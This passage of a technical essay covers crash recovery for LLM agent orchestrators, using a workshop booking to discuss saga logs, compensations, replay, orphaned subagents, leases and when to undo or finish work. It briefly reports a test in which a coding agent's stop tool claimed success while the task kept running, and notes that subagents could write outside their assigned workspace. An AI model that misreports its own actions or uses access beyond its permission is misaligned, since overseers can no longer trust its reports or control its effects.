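| after the airline commits, before the reply | the intent | yes | there may be a booking |
| after the reply, before logging it | the intent | yes | there may be a booking |
| after logging the reply | the intent and the receipt | yes | there is a booking, and QX7F2M identifies it |

The inference in the first row holds only if every call goes through the software that writes the log. If the subagent can also buy a ticket through a browser, the log may be empty even after a purchase.

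The three middle rows are difficult because the same log entry can appear whether or not the booking was made. Garcia-Molina and Salem avoided this problem by keeping the steps and the log in one database. The airline has its own database, so its commit and the company's log entry can each happen without the other.

*Agent libOS* narrows the gap by distinguishing an intent that the software has only prepared from a request that may have begun to leave. When the runtime can certify that sending never started, the successor can abandon the intent and release anything reserved for it. Otherwise the outcome stays unknown, and *Agent libOS* doesn't treat a timeout, a missing reply or the death of the process as evidence that the action didn't happen. If the software writes a mark immediately before sending, the absence of the mark shows that the request didn't go out, but the mark can also be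 present when the process crashed before anything left the machine. Writing the mark after sending would be worse, because neither its presence nor its absence would settle whether the airline has a request to act on.

The runtime also treats a single-use permission as used when the outcome is unknown. If a manager had approved one payment to the venue, a successor could not use the same approval to pay again.

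The last of the uncertain cases is partly avoidable. The software should log the airline's reply before passing it to the model, as *Agent libOS* normally does. Otherwise the subagent could read the booking reference, email it to the traveller and crash, and the log would still list the booking as uncertain. If the reply is lost, the successor still has to ask the airline what happened.

### Registering the compensation before the action

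In the 1987 design, a program names the compensating transaction at the end of each step. That works when a step either commits along with its log entry or has no effect, but a call to an outside service can take effect before anything is logged. If the airline sells the ticket and the subagent crashes before registering the cancellation, a coordinator that runs only registered compensations will leave the flight booked.

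Temporal's current documentation recommends registering the compensation before the action runs, in case, for example, a call charges a credit card and then fails before reporting success. The same page says that registering afterwards is acceptable when an action either happens completely or not at all, and that doing so makes the compensation simpler to write. The page's introduction describes registering compensations as each step completes, but its code in all four languages and its list of best practices put registration first.

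Registering the compensation before the action runs means that it may be called when there is nothing to undo. It must treat that case as a success, and it must be idempotent because the coordinator may crash and run it again. This rules out some compensations that would be correct in a database saga. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, the compensation subtracts one from the number of reservations. If the reservation was never made, this removes somebody else's seat from the count. "Delete the reservation made under workshop-31-T1" is safe whether or not the reservation was made, and it is safe to repeat.

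The inputs to a compensating action also have to exist before the original step runs. The company can't register "cancel booking QX7F2M" before buying the flight, because the airline hasn't issued that reference yet. In Temporal's example, the compensations take the original request as their input, which the program has from the start. The flight's record similarly starts with the company's own key, with the booking reference added when the airline replies. This works only if the airline lets customers look up a booking by a key they chose. Otherwise, the entry is still useful as a warning that somebody needs to search the airline's bookings by passenger and date.

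Naming a compensation early helps only if the recovery rule uses it. In Microsoft's framework, a developer supplies the undo address when adding the step, before it runs. But if the step exceeds its time limit, the framework marks it as failed, and it compensates only steps marked as committed. In the workshop example, it would cancel the hotel and the flight, skip the deposit, and mark the saga as completed, even though the venue might have the €500. A separate label for steps that time out, such as "possibly done", would keep the deposit on the list.

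### Replaying a program from its history

The list of compensations in Temporal's example is an ordinary variable in the program's memory. It survives a crash because the durable execution engine can rebuild it by rerunning the program. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* explains this method using a program that takes a pizza order, looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill.

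While the program runs, it issues commands to the engine, for instance to make an outside call or start a timer. The engine's server stores the resulting events, including the result of each completed call, in its own database. If the machine running the program crashes during a task, the server waits for a time limit, 10 seconds by default, then schedules the task again. A second machine fetches the history and runs the program from the first line with the original input. When the program repeats a completed call, the engine matches the command against the history and returns the stored result without making the call again. Once the program passes the last recorded event, the engine carries out its commands as usual.

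For the workshop, the program would repeat the flight and hotel steps without buying anything. It would put both cancellations back on its list and reach the deposit step with its memory restored.

Replay fails if the program makes a different decision the second time. In the walkthrough, a program draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is at least 50. In the first run it draws 84 and starts a timer. During replay it draws 14, skips the timer and requests the daily report, but the next event in the history is the timer. The engine can't continue because the request doesn't match the history. It treats the mismatch as a temporary fault and keeps retrying, so the job can stay stuck until a developer fixes the code.

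A language model that chooses the next step can cause the same trouble. Temporal (2025) describes a holiday agent that books a flight to Whistler, crashes before finding a hotel and, after restarting, books a flight to Japan. The solution is to treat the model like any other outside service. The program calls the model, the engine records its answer, and during replay the program reads "Whistler" from the history instead of calling the model again. The model can still make new decisions after the point of the crash. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. Resonate's *Recovery Protocol* describes another engine that keeps the necessary state outside any single process and uses it to avoid repeating finished work when a function restarts from the beginning.

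Recorded outputs preserve the agent's past decisions, but a call that was in progress during the crash has no result in the history, so the engine may repeat it. That is why Temporal recommends an idempotency key for every forward action. Losing a model's answer is less serious. The repeated call may return a different answer, but nothing has acted on the first one unless the model call itself triggered tools that affect the outside world.

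The history is also incomplete as a saga log for anyone who can't run the program. It records that the hotel confirmed a booking, but which cancellation goes with that booking is defined in the code, so replay has to run the code to recover it. If a person stopped the orchestrator because it was misbehaving, the principal may not want to run it again just to find out what to cancel. Writing each compensation into the log as a separate entry lets a different program or a person read it without running the orchestrator.

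### Compensations fixed in advance and compensations added along the way

Compensation is static when a developer writes all of it before the job starts, and dynamic when the program adds to it while running, as the workshop's subagent has to. Computer scientists have studied how much this distinction matters.

The static and dynamic rules differ partly in the order in which compensations run. In *Static vs Dynamic SAGAs*, Lanese (2010) considers two steps, A1 and A2, that run in parallel and have the compensations B1 and B2. Under the static rule, the system may run B1 and B2 in either order, because the program's structure puts neither step first. Under the dynamic rule, the order depends on the actual run, so if A1 finished before A2, B2 runs before B1. Lanese's example is a ship that takes on two kinds of goods in either order. If the second load ends up on top of the first, it has to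 come off first. He shows that the static rule allows every sequence that the dynamic rule allows, and others too.

When several subagents work at once, the log must record the order in which their steps finished. Clocks on different machines can disagree by more than the time between two bookings, so it is safer to number the log entries as they arrive.

Static and dynamic compensation also differ in what a program can express. In *On the Expressive Power of Primitives for Compensation Handling*, Lanese, Vaz and Ferreira (2010) compare static compensation with two dynamic kinds. In parallel recovery, a running program can add compensations, but they all run side by side. In general dynamic recovery, it can also combine new and old compensations in other ways, such as putting a new one before the old ones. They prove that parallel recovery can be translated into static compensation while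 preserving how programs fit together, and that no such translation exists for general dynamic recovery, which is therefore strictly more expressive.

Lanese and Zavattaro (2013), in *Decidability Results for Dynamic Installation of Compensation Handlers*, point out that these results depend strongly on the conditions a translation must meet, and that researchers disagree about those conditions. They instead asked whether an algorithm can decide, for every program in a small formal language, whether the program is certain to stop.

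| What the program may do to its stored compensation | Workshop example | Can an algorithm always decide whether the program stops? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (static) | the hotel's cancellation never changes | yes |
| add another to run in parallel | also delete the calendar entry, at any point | yes |
| replace it | after 18:00, cancel the hotel and pay its charge | yes |
| build a new one around it (nested) | cancel the hotel, then do whatever was stored before | no |

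The proof for the last row uses compensations as counters. A program can represent the number 5 as a compensation with five steps. It counts up by adding a step, and counts down by triggering the compensation and storing a new one with one fewer step. With a few such counters it can simulate any other program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

The nested form also suits a subagent that plans as it goes, because putting each new cancellation in front of the old ones produces a saga's reverse order. The theorem is less of a problem in practice than it might seem, because it applies to a language in which compensations can grow without limit. A developer can cap the number of steps, and anyone can check a four-step workshop by reading its log. The results do support keeping an ordered log that a subagent can extend while it works, since unordered undo commands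 would lose information that recovery needs.

### Where the log has to live

The log must be outside the orchestrator's process, preferably on a different machine. In Anthropic's later design, the session is an append-only log, so software can add entries but can't change old ones. It is separate from both the program that calls the model and the container in which the model's code runs. If the calling program fails, a new copy uses the session's identifier to fetch the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* lists the log's contents as every model call, tool call and result. That gives a successor a good account of what happened, but a developer still has to add the compensations.

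The saga log also has to be stored outside the agent's own saved state. Suppose somebody restores the subagent to a snapshot from 13:45, before it bought the flight. If that also restored the log, the record of the flight would disappear, but the booking would remain in the airline's system. *Agent libOS* keeps its records of external effects when it restores a snapshot. Full snapshots also take more resources to store as the agent's context grows, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. A record like the flight's is a few lines long, and the software only needs one for each action with a side effect.

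A subagent's entries must be traceable to the job as well as survive. Temporal lets a parent program start a child program for each part of a plan, and each child has its own history. A coordinator that reads only the parent's history would see that a child was arranging travel, but would have to open the child's history to find the hotel's booking reference. *Agent libOS* supervises a tree of agents as one run. It links each action to the calls and permissions that led to it, and marks the run as needing attention if any effect in it is unresolved.

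The orchestrator should log that it is about to start a subagent, then start it with the job's identifier. The subagent puts that identifier on all its entries and passes it on to any subagents of its own. If the orchestrator crashes just after starting the subagent, a search for workshop-31 will still find the flight. If the orchestrator had waited until afterwards to record the subagent's name, the flight's record might be in a log that nobody knew to open.

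A shared log also makes it easier to follow Garg's advice to keep a subagent's details out of the orchestrator's context. The subagent can write booking references straight to the log, where a successor will find them. If it waited until the end to report everything, a crash at 14:02 would leave the successor with no references. A subagent run by another company may be unwilling to write to the log, in which case the orchestrator should insist on receiving each receipt as it arrives.

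With these arrangements, the log for workshop-31 at 14:02 would contain receipts and cancellations for the flight and the hotel, the hotel's 18:00 deadline, and the deposit request with its key but no receipt. It would contain no intent for the invitations, so a successor could be confident that none had gone out, as long as the subagent could not send email without going through the log.

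## Who triggers compensation when the orchestrator is gone?

Even with a complete saga log, some program or person has to notice that workshop-31 has stopped, read the log and act on it. While the orchestrator is running, it usually triggers compensation itself. In Temporal's account-opening example, the program catches the error from a failed step and runs its list of compensations in reverse order before it ends. Microsoft's agent toolkit requires the calling program to call a function named `compensate` after a step fails. If that caller is an orchestrator that has crashed, nothing calls the function.

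The toolkit's documented interface also has no call for loading a saga that an earlier process left behind. A program can list active sagas and look one up by its identifier, but a developer would have to save the saga's record and write the code to load it. The public preview stores checkpoints but doesn't use them to skip finished work. Its replay plan returns every step unchanged, so a replacement that followed it for the workshop would start by buying the flight again.

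### How the orchestrator ended

Whether a program's own clean-up code runs depends on how the program ended.

| What happened to the orchestrator | Does its clean-up code run? |
|---|---|
| a step failed and the program caught the error | yes |
| somebody cancelled it through a durable execution engine | yes, if the developer provided for cancellation |
| its machine crashed, and a durable execution engine had its history | later, after another machine resumes the program |
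| the hosting platform stopped it | only until the platform's grace period ends |
| somebody terminated or killed it, or the whole job ran out of time | no |
| its machine crashed, and no engine had its history | no |

Temporal treats cancelling and terminating a program as separate operations. Cancellation sends the running program a request, so its code can compensate before it ends. Termination ends the run at once, and no more of the program's code runs. A time limit on the whole run has the same effect when it expires, which is a good reason to follow Temporal's advice not to set one on a saga and to let compensations retry until they succeed. In the Go version, cancelling the program also cancels any calls it makes afterwards, including the compensating ones, unless the developer runs them in a separate, "disconnected" context.

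Restate, another durable execution engine, also distinguishes cancelling, which lets the code compensate, from killing, which doesn't. In AWS Step Functions, Amazon's workflow service, developers attach error handling to individual steps, so it doesn't run when somebody stops the whole execution or when the execution exceeds its overall time limit. In both cases the service can publish an event, which a developer can use to start a separate clean-up program.

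If the subagent runs as a child of the orchestrator, the engine also needs a rule for what happens to the child when the parent closes, which Temporal calls the parent-close policy. By default the engine terminates the child, so the workshop's subagent would lose its chance to cancel anything. A developer can instead have the engine send the child a cancellation request, so that its code can cancel the hotel and the flight, or abandon the child, which lets it keep running. The policy applies only when the parent's run has closed. If the orchestrator's machine crashes, the run is still open, and the engine leaves the child alone while it looks for another machine.

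Many agents don't run on this kind of engine. Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, studied 433 open-source agent systems that use the LangGraph framework and run in containers, packaged programs that a hosting platform can stop and replace at any time. To stop a container, Docker sends the program a shutdown signal, waits ten seconds by default and then kills it. LangGraph's production server allows up to 180 seconds for running work to finish, but all eight deployments of it that the researchers could assess had kept the ten-second limit. In three of the 15 systems that relied on their own container image to deliver the signal, it never reached the application.

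Ten seconds may be enough for an orchestrator to cancel a hotel and a flight if it has already prepared both requests, but probably not if it first has to ask a model what to cancel. If it is killed immediately, it has no time to do either. Mastouri and colleagues found that 14 of the 22 systems that create sandboxes or other billable resources either release them only in shutdown code, which doesn't run when the process is killed, or don't release them at all.

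A stop command may also leave the task running. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested how three coding agents stop a background task. Claude Code's tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running in all five trials. Codex CLI stopped the task properly. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) found that killing the agent's engine also ended the running command in all three trials, but the command kept running after a user pressed Stop and after a timeout. Whoever compensates for the workshop should therefore first check that the subagent has ended. Otherwise it might book another hotel just after somebody cancels the first one.

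Cancelling a request to a tool or another agent guarantees even less. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a client can send a notice that it no longer wants a result. The server should then stop working, but it may ignore the notice if it has already finished or can't stop. The client should also ignore any reply that arrives afterwards, but doing so with the venue deposit would be a mistake because a late reply might contain the only receipt. Agent2Agent, a standard for messages between agents, lets one agent ask another to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success, and the other agent can refuse if the task is already over. Neither protocol guarantees that cancelling will reverse what has already happened, so if the hotel confirmed the room before the notice arrived, the company still has the room.

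### Six candidates at 14:02

When the clean-up code can't run, something outside the orchestrator has to take over. The table compares six candidates, assuming the saga log survived.

| Candidate | What it needs | What it can't establish alone | What it would do for the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine that resumes the orchestrator's program | the program, its history and a working machine | whether the venue took the deposit | replay the flight and hotel steps from the history, then retry the deposit or compensate |
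| Separate recovery coordinator | the saga log, access to the providers and a rule for choosing a direction | whether the venue took the deposit; any purpose the orchestrator didn't log | list two completed steps and one doubtful one, ask the venue, then finish or cancel |
| Orphaned subagent | a sign that its orchestrator is gone, its own receipts and instructions for that case | what other subagents have done; whether a new orchestrator is coming | hold back the invitations and wait to be adopted, keeping an eye on the 18:00 deadline |
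| Providers | an expiry time agreed in advance | anything about the rest of the job | nothing, because both bookings are confirmed; a hold would lapse at 18:00 |
| Periodic sweep | a list of open sagas and a way to search the providers' records | whether a silent orchestrator is dead or slow | find an unfinished saga at its next pass and look for the payment in the venue's records |
| Human operator | an alert and a readable log | effects that neither the log nor a provider shows | phone the venue, then decide before 18:00 |

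The candidates differ mainly in how soon they act and how much of the plan they have.

### Resuming the same program

A resumed program has the most complete information, because it continues the orchestrator's plan. Temporal's engine can resume a program after a crash, but ordinary deployments often can't. Of the 61 systems in Mastouri and colleagues' collection that run agents in background tasks, 54 have no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run, although the agent's saved state survives a restart in 28 of those 54. Of the other seven, six use a queue that redelivers unfinished work, and one checks for unfinished runs when it starts up.

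The researchers then killed three of these systems mid-run, restarted them and waited 300 seconds. They repeated each test three times, with a live model answering the agents' requests. One system, LambChat, resumed within 30 seconds and finished. Another, IdeaGo, kept its completed progress, but the run stayed marked "in progress" and never moved, which shows that saving an agent's state and resuming its work are separate pieces of engineering. The sample was small and consisted of open-source projects chosen partly because the researchers could run them without paid services, so the failure rate is weak evidence about large commercial systems.

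Resuming an interrupted run can repeat work. When the researchers interrupted two systems on LangGraph's production server, the server finished the runs between 10 and 221 seconds later, but it reran the interrupted step, including its model call. If that step had been the deposit, the venue could have received a second payment request. One system without any resumption mechanism did worse, starting a new run when the researchers resubmitted the request and repeating every earlier model call.

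Resuming an agent twice can also do damage. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a live test in which a LangGraph agent paused for approval before using a tool. The tool ran once after approval. When the agent was resumed again with an edited decision, it repeated its first answer and ran the tool again with the old value. In another test, with OpenAI's agent software, a new process restored a saved session and did not repeat a charge. Depending on the framework, an operator who presses "restart" while an engine is already restarting the orchestrator could therefore cause a second payment.

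*L3M* (2026) describes a runtime with no separate recovery procedure. It records each intended action before the action leaves the process. A new process closes whatever the dead one left open the same way it handles an ordinary interruption. Developers therefore exercise the recovery code in normal use, which is an advantage over code that runs only after a crash. Calls whose results were lost in the crash still need to be checked with the provider.

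### A coordinator that reads the log

A recovery coordinator doesn't need the orchestrator's program, so a person can permanently stop a misbehaving orchestrator and still have its bookings cancelled. The saga daemon of 1987 was based on this idea. *SagaLLM* (2025) also claims that its stored context allows compensation when the original agents are unavailable.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes the most thorough kill test of such a coordinator. The Janus system logs each decision before the permitted action goes ahead. Its coordinator works out a saga's state from the log alone and always appends a record before acting on the state that follows from it, so a new coordinator reading the same log arrives at the same state.

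Arslan killed the coordinator at every transition of a set of scenarios and checked that the resumed saga reached the same outcome as an uninterrupted run. The scenarios included a step that keeps failing and has to be unwound, a compensation that itself fails, and a sub-saga whose parent fails. He killed the coordinator 144 times when it ran inside the test program and 81 times when it ran as a separate service, and the outcomes matched every time. Arslan was testing his own software, alone and on one laptop, but killing the coordinator at every transition is a much more demanding test than killing it at a few convenient points.

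A coordinator that survives still needs the log to survive. In a separate drill, Arslan killed the process that wrote the log and promoted a copy. The copy accepted its first new entry after 185 milliseconds, but it was missing one of the 40 entries that the old process had acknowledged. If that entry were the receipt for the workshop's flight, the coordinator would have to search the airline's bookings. Confirming each entry only after a second machine has stored it would make the log slower but prevent this loss.

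The coordinator also needs something to carry out its instructions. Arslan ran five loan applications in which the payment succeeded and a later notice failed. The coordinator reported that each payment needed compensation, and the lending application made the refunds. If the only code for cancelling a hotel booking is in the orchestrator's program, a new coordinator will have a correct list of cancellations but no way to make them. The code and login details must be kept where the coordinator can use them.

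### What the subagent can do on its own

The subagent made the bookings, has the receipts and may still be running at 14:02. In all 45 runs in *Ring-0 by Default*, subagents could write outside their assigned workspace whenever their parents could. An orphan may well have the technical access to cancel everything it booked, but that doesn't mean it has permission to.

The main difficulty is finding out that the orchestrator has gone. Multi-agent systems often use heartbeats, short messages sent at regular intervals to show that a process is alive. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025), a coordinator uses them to detect crashed workers, and marks a failed worker as absent if enough healthy ones remain. An orphaned subagent needs heartbeats from its orchestrator instead. Even then, missing heartbeats don't prove that the orchestrator has failed. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and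 colleagues (2026) point out in *LogAct* that a machine can appear to have failed when it loses its network connection, then come back once reconnected.

Passing the problem upwards doesn't help either. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* has agents retry and compensate for their own failures, and report to the next agent in the chain of calls if recovery fails. That is sensible for an ordinary error in the hotel step, but when the next agent is the dead orchestrator, no one receives the report unless somebody has named another recipient.

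Databases had this problem long before agents did, because two-phase commit could leave them waiting for a lost coordinator. XA, a 1991 standard for connecting databases to such a coordinator, lets a database that has waited too long commit or abort on its own. Engineers call this a heuristic decision. It frees the locked records, but one database may commit while another aborts, and XA has a result code for that mixed outcome. The database must store its decision until the coordinator returns and tells the database to discard it.

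Orphaned subagents that each follow their own judgement would produce the same mixture, with no locks to limit the damage. Suppose the company had given the venue to a second subagent. If the travel subagent cancels its bookings when the orchestrator goes silent and the venue subagent retries the deposit, the company ends up with a hall but no travel to get people there. It is safer if every orphan starts no new steps, brings its log entries up to date and waits for a new coordinator. If a deadline such as 18:00 arrives first, the orphan can follow an instruction that the orchestrator recorded when it delegated the work.

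### When the sub-job is already finished

An orchestrator can also die after a subagent has finished and exited. Suppose the travel subagent had reported both bookings at 13:58, and the orchestrator crashed while another subagent was dealing with the venue. No orphan is left to cancel the bookings, but they may still need compensating because the larger job failed. The same problem arises in the nested sagas of Garcia-Molina and colleagues, where an inner saga can finish before the outer one.

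Chrysanthis and Ramamritham describe delegation, in which one transaction hands another the responsibility for committing or aborting an operation. In a saga the hotel booking has already committed, so the subagent would instead hand over the duty to compensate for it. Before it exits, the subagent should add its cancellations to the orchestrator's saga log, in an order that a coordinator can follow. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham also describe models in which some child transactions are vital, meaning the parent can commit only if they do. If the log marked the venue as vital and a welcome gift as optional, a coordinator wouldn't have to cancel the whole workshop because the gift couldn't be ordered.

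In Janus, developers must choose whether a sub-saga cascades, so that its commit follows its parent's, or commits by itself. Travel for the workshop belongs in a cascading sub-saga. If the subagent also renewed the company's annual subscription to a booking service, the renewal could reasonably commit by itself.

In WS-BusinessActivity, a standard for long-running work between web services, each participant undoes its own work, but the coordinator tells it when. This suits a hotel booking, because the hotel knows best how to cancel it. After a participant reports that it has completed its part, it waits for the coordinator to send either "close", which lets it discard its record of the job, or "compensate", which tells it to undo the work. If the coordinator never returns, neither message comes, and the participant has to keep its compensation ready indefinitely. *Providing Fault Tolerance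 for Transactional Web Services* (Vasquez, 2006) uses logs to recover participating services after a failure. The logs restore a participant's record of what it did, but it still needs the coordinator's message to know whether to close or compensate.

For agents, it seems safer to keep the compensation in the orchestrator's saga log, because a subagent may exist for only a few minutes, whereas the web services this standard connects were meant to keep running.

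### Sweeps, providers and people

A periodic sweep needs no signal from the dead orchestrator. It runs every few minutes, looks for sagas with no end recorded in the log, and compares them with the providers' records. At 14:15 it could find that workshop-31 has a deposit request without a receipt and query the venue about it. It can also find a booking missing from the log, such as a ticket the subagent bought through a browser, if it searches by traveller and date as well as by key. It is the only automatic candidate in the table that looks for unrecorded effects.

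Some jobs need only a sweep. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests using just a timer, a lock and a fresh read of the original records for jobs that have no valuable state to lose in a crash, don't wait for outside events and have no irreversible effects. The workshop meets none of these conditions, so it also needs a saga log.

A sweep that runs once a night would find the hotel booking several hours after free cancellation ended, but one that runs very often may treat an orchestrator as dead when it is only waiting for a slow model. If the sweep finds no receipt, it should follow the rule in *Agent libOS*, which blocks automatic replay until a registered check supplies enough evidence of what happened.

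Providers can limit the damage without seeing the log, but only where the subagent took a reservation that expires. Operators handle whatever remains, which in Microsoft's toolkit includes any saga whose compensation has failed. Temporal likewise recommends logging a failed compensation, continuing with the others and alerting somebody if the failure persists. The engine in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* is stricter about uncertain calls. After a kill, it either labels each unanswered call "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or pauses the conversation until a person resolves the uncertainty.

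The alert to the operator should list the flight, the hotel and the doubtful deposit, with their amounts and the 18:00 deadline. Otherwise the operator will spend the first half hour reconstructing these details. The operator can't tell from the saga's state alone whether the workshop will happen, because Microsoft's toolkit uses "completed" both when every step succeeded and when every compensation did.

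A sensible arrangement uses expiring holds, where providers offer them, to limit the loss, an engine or a coordinator to do most of the recovery, a sweep to find anything they missed, and a person to handle what the software can't resolve.

### Central and event-driven coordination

So far, one program has directed every participant in the saga. Developers can also build a saga without a central director, using choreography, in which each service reacts to events that other services publish. If the workshop were booked this way, a "flight booked" event would prompt the hotel service to reserve a room, and a "venue failed" event would prompt the flight and hotel services to cancel their bookings. Once the first event is published, losing the program that started the job doesn't stop the services.

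*Accompanist* (2026) proves that if processes can crash and restart from their initial state at any time, either all of them succeed or all of them run their compensations. The proof requires a durable message queue that keeps events until the restarted process has handled them. It also assumes that processes make the same decisions when they run again, so it would cover a subagent only if the system replayed its model's recorded answers.

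Reactions are also harder to set up for agents, because they must be written before they are needed and the workshop's orchestrator makes its plan as it goes. Before the subagent books the hotel, the orchestrator would have to register "cancel the hotel if the venue fails" with a service that will keep running after the orchestrator stops. Also, at 14:02 the company has observed only a timed-out request to the venue, not a failure. Unless some program publishes an event for the timeout, the travel services will never react.

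Experiments on how agents share information give some support to designs without a single point of control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an earlier fault-injection study of 29,000 executions. When messages between agents were faulty, groups whose agents could communicate directly kept 53% of their task success. Groups organised as a chain or a hierarchy kept about 3%, because they had no other route for the lost information. In 21% of failures, there was no immediate sign of a problem. The study doesn't settle which design copes better with a lost orchestrator, because the planners kept running and it measured task success rather than compensation, such as cancelling a hotel booking.

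Central coordination with a separate log seems better for jobs that an agent plans as it goes. If the orchestrator disappears, another coordinator can read the log and take over, and an operator can see the whole job in one place. In a choreographed saga, where services react to each other's events, the operator would have to gather that information from several services. Choreography works better when the steps are the same every time, as in order processing, because developers can write and test the reactions in advance.

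### One coordinator at a time

If an engine, a sweep and an operator all respond to the same crash, they can interfere with each other. Two coordinators that both cancel the hotel do no harm if the cancellation is idempotent. It is dangerous if one tries to complete the work while the other tries to undo it. For example, one could send the invitations at 14:12 while the other cancels the flight.

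The usual protection is a claim on the saga, such as a lease, which lapses unless its holder keeps renewing it. Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds and the orchestrator last renewed it at 14:01:40. A recovery coordinator can take over at 14:02:40. But if the orchestrator's machine had only frozen, it may resume mid-instruction at 14:05 and continue as though it still held the lease. Each new claim therefore needs a higher number than the last, and the log must reject entries that carry an old number. This is called fencing. Arslan uses a lease to fence off a log writer that another process has replaced.

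In LogAct, the component that asks the model for the next action is called the driver. It writes each intended action to the log before another component carries it out. A new driver's first entry declares that it is now in charge. Suppose that entry gets position 9 and the old driver's intention to email the invitations arrives at position 10. Every component that reads the log must ignore entry 10 because the old driver's entry comes after the new driver's declaration. The old driver shuts itself down when it reads entry 9.

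LogAct's design also lets a standby use a model to examine the old driver's log before taking over. This could help when an orchestrator is slow but healthy, because taking over unnecessarily wastes work. The standby still needs to write its claim, since the model may misread the log.

A claim only stops programs that check it. The airline can't see the company's log, so it will accept requests from both the old orchestrator and the new coordinator. Balakrishnan and colleagues face the same limit with the component that carries out actions. Its replacement must either cut the old one off from the outside services or use services that tolerate duplicate requests. For the workshop, the company could send all calls through one gateway that holds the login details and checks the current claim number. The gateway can't recall a request that left at 14:01, so the deposit remains in doubt whoever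 holds the claim.

The log should record the claim and whether the coordinator chose to complete or undo the work. If a coordinator decides to cancel a trip and crashes after cancelling the hotel, its successor should cancel the flight. Without a record of that decision, the successor might see a flight with no hotel and book a new room.

### Has anyone killed the orchestrator?

No published test appears to kill a language-model orchestrator while its subagents have unfinished bookings or payments and then check whether another program completes or cancels them, though several tests come close.

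| Work | What the testers disrupted | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mastouri and colleagues | deployed agent systems, with a live model | whether saved state survived and runs resumed |
| Arslan | the saga coordinator, at every transition | whether the saga reached the right outcome |
| *Resume Means Resume* | resumption of live agents | whether a tool ran twice |
| *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* | the engine that runs the agent | whether the log accounted for every call |

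Mastouri and colleagues ran the most realistic tests, because they killed complete systems in the form developers had shipped. They didn't test compensation, and they left out the release of outside resources because that would have required paid accounts. Arslan tested compensation, but he killed nothing in his separate experiments with a live model. He also compared his own system, Janus, with 14 related systems. By his reading, only *Resume Means Resume* had a full crash test of the kind he used, and it doesn't cover compensation. He lists no crash test for SagaLLM, so its claim about unavailable agents rests on its design. However, a blank in his table means only that a paper doesn't mention such a test, and he was comparing other people's work with his own.

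Two other papers with promising titles don't test the loss of an orchestrator. *OrchestraBench* (2026) uses the prompt to introduce failures, such as an ambiguous instruction or a tool error, into a chain of arithmetic problems. Across 150 runs with a Claude model, the agent recovered from every tool error because it could do the arithmetic without the tool. It recovered from only 70% when the same calculation was presented as a loan approval. An agent can't book a hotel without a working booking tool, so even the perfect score has little bearing on the workshop. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults into tools, context and outputs, but the orchestrator keeps running and can handle them.

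The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to set up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends killing a worker after an outside action succeeds but before the worker records it. The replacement worker should then return the earlier result, bring the outside system to the same state, or stop and report that the outcome is unknown. For the workshop, a tester would use simulated providers, kill the orchestrator after the venue accepts the deposit, and leave the subagent running. At 18:00, the tester would count the flights, rooms and payments and compare them with the saga log.

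## Should the work be undone, finished or left alone, and who may decide?

Suppose that at 14:10 a recovery coordinator has claimed workshop-31 and read its log. It can cancel the flight and the hotel, go ahead with the deposit and the invitations, or leave everything alone and ask the company's events manager. Database theory has a rule for choosing between undoing the work and finishing it, and simple arithmetic shows when waiting is better. But the coordinator still needs permission to act, and there may be no program still running that has it.

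### Before and after the pivot

*A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) sorts the steps of a job that runs across several independent databases by how a system can recover when the job fails. A compensatable step is one that a later action can make up for. A retriable step will succeed eventually if the system keeps trying. A job can also have at most one pivot, a step that may fail for good and that no later action can make up for once it succeeds.

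A sound order puts the compensatable steps first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If anything fails before the pivot takes effect, the system can undo the completed steps because each has a compensation. Once the pivot has taken effect, every remaining step will succeed with enough attempts, so the system can finish the work.

Other orders do create such a point. If the subagent had sent the invitations first and the venue had then refused the deposit, fifty customers would hold invitations to a hall the company didn't have. If it had paid the deposit before looking for a hotel, and every hotel was full, the company would have spent €500 on a workshop with nowhere for its staff to stay. Two pivots in one job cause the same problem, because the second can fail after the first has succeeded. Later researchers relaxed this limit by letting a job include alternatives, so a second pivot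 is acceptable if the job can fall back on steps that are certain to succeed. If the workshop also needed a non-refundable caterer, for example, the fallback might be to buy sandwiches on the day.

The workshop's plan has the right order. The flight and the hotel are compensatable, the deposit is the pivot, and the invitations are more or less retriable, because a mail server that is down now will probably accept them later. But if the hotel keeps the full €300 after 18:00, its booking becomes a second pivot at that moment, whether or not the venue has its deposit. Delay alone can therefore make a plan that was sound at 14:00 unsound.

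Mehrotra and colleagues also provided a commit protocol and a way to schedule jobs that run at the same time, but airlines and venues wouldn't take part in either, so only the ordering applies to the workshop. The ordering establishes only whether a job can be undone or finished, so after the pivot a system can still finish a job that the principal no longer wants.

### What a wrong guess costs

Let p be the chance that the company still wants the workshop, and suppose cancelling the travel now and rebooking it later would cost an extra €150. The table counts only money lost beyond the workshop's planned price. It assumes the venue hasn't received the deposit, and that if the company no longer wants the workshop, it finds this out before 18:00.

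| Choice | If the workshop is unwanted | If it is wanted | Expected cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | €60 | €210 | 60 + 150p |
| Finish | €560 | €0 | 560(1 − p) |

Finishing an unwanted workshop costs €560 because the company loses the deposit and still has to pay €60 to cancel the flight. Undoing is better when

60 + 150p < 560(1 − p),

which means when p is below 500/710, or about 0.70. More generally, the threshold is D/(D + F + R), where D is the money that finishing would commit for good, F is the cancellation fee and R is the extra cost of rebooking. A large non-refundable payment still to come favours undoing, and expensive rebooking favours finishing.

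If the venue already has the deposit, the €500 is gone whatever the coordinator does, so it shouldn't affect the choice. Undoing still costs 60 + 150p, but finishing costs 60(1 − p), because the only step left is sending the invitations. Finishing is at least as good at every value of p.

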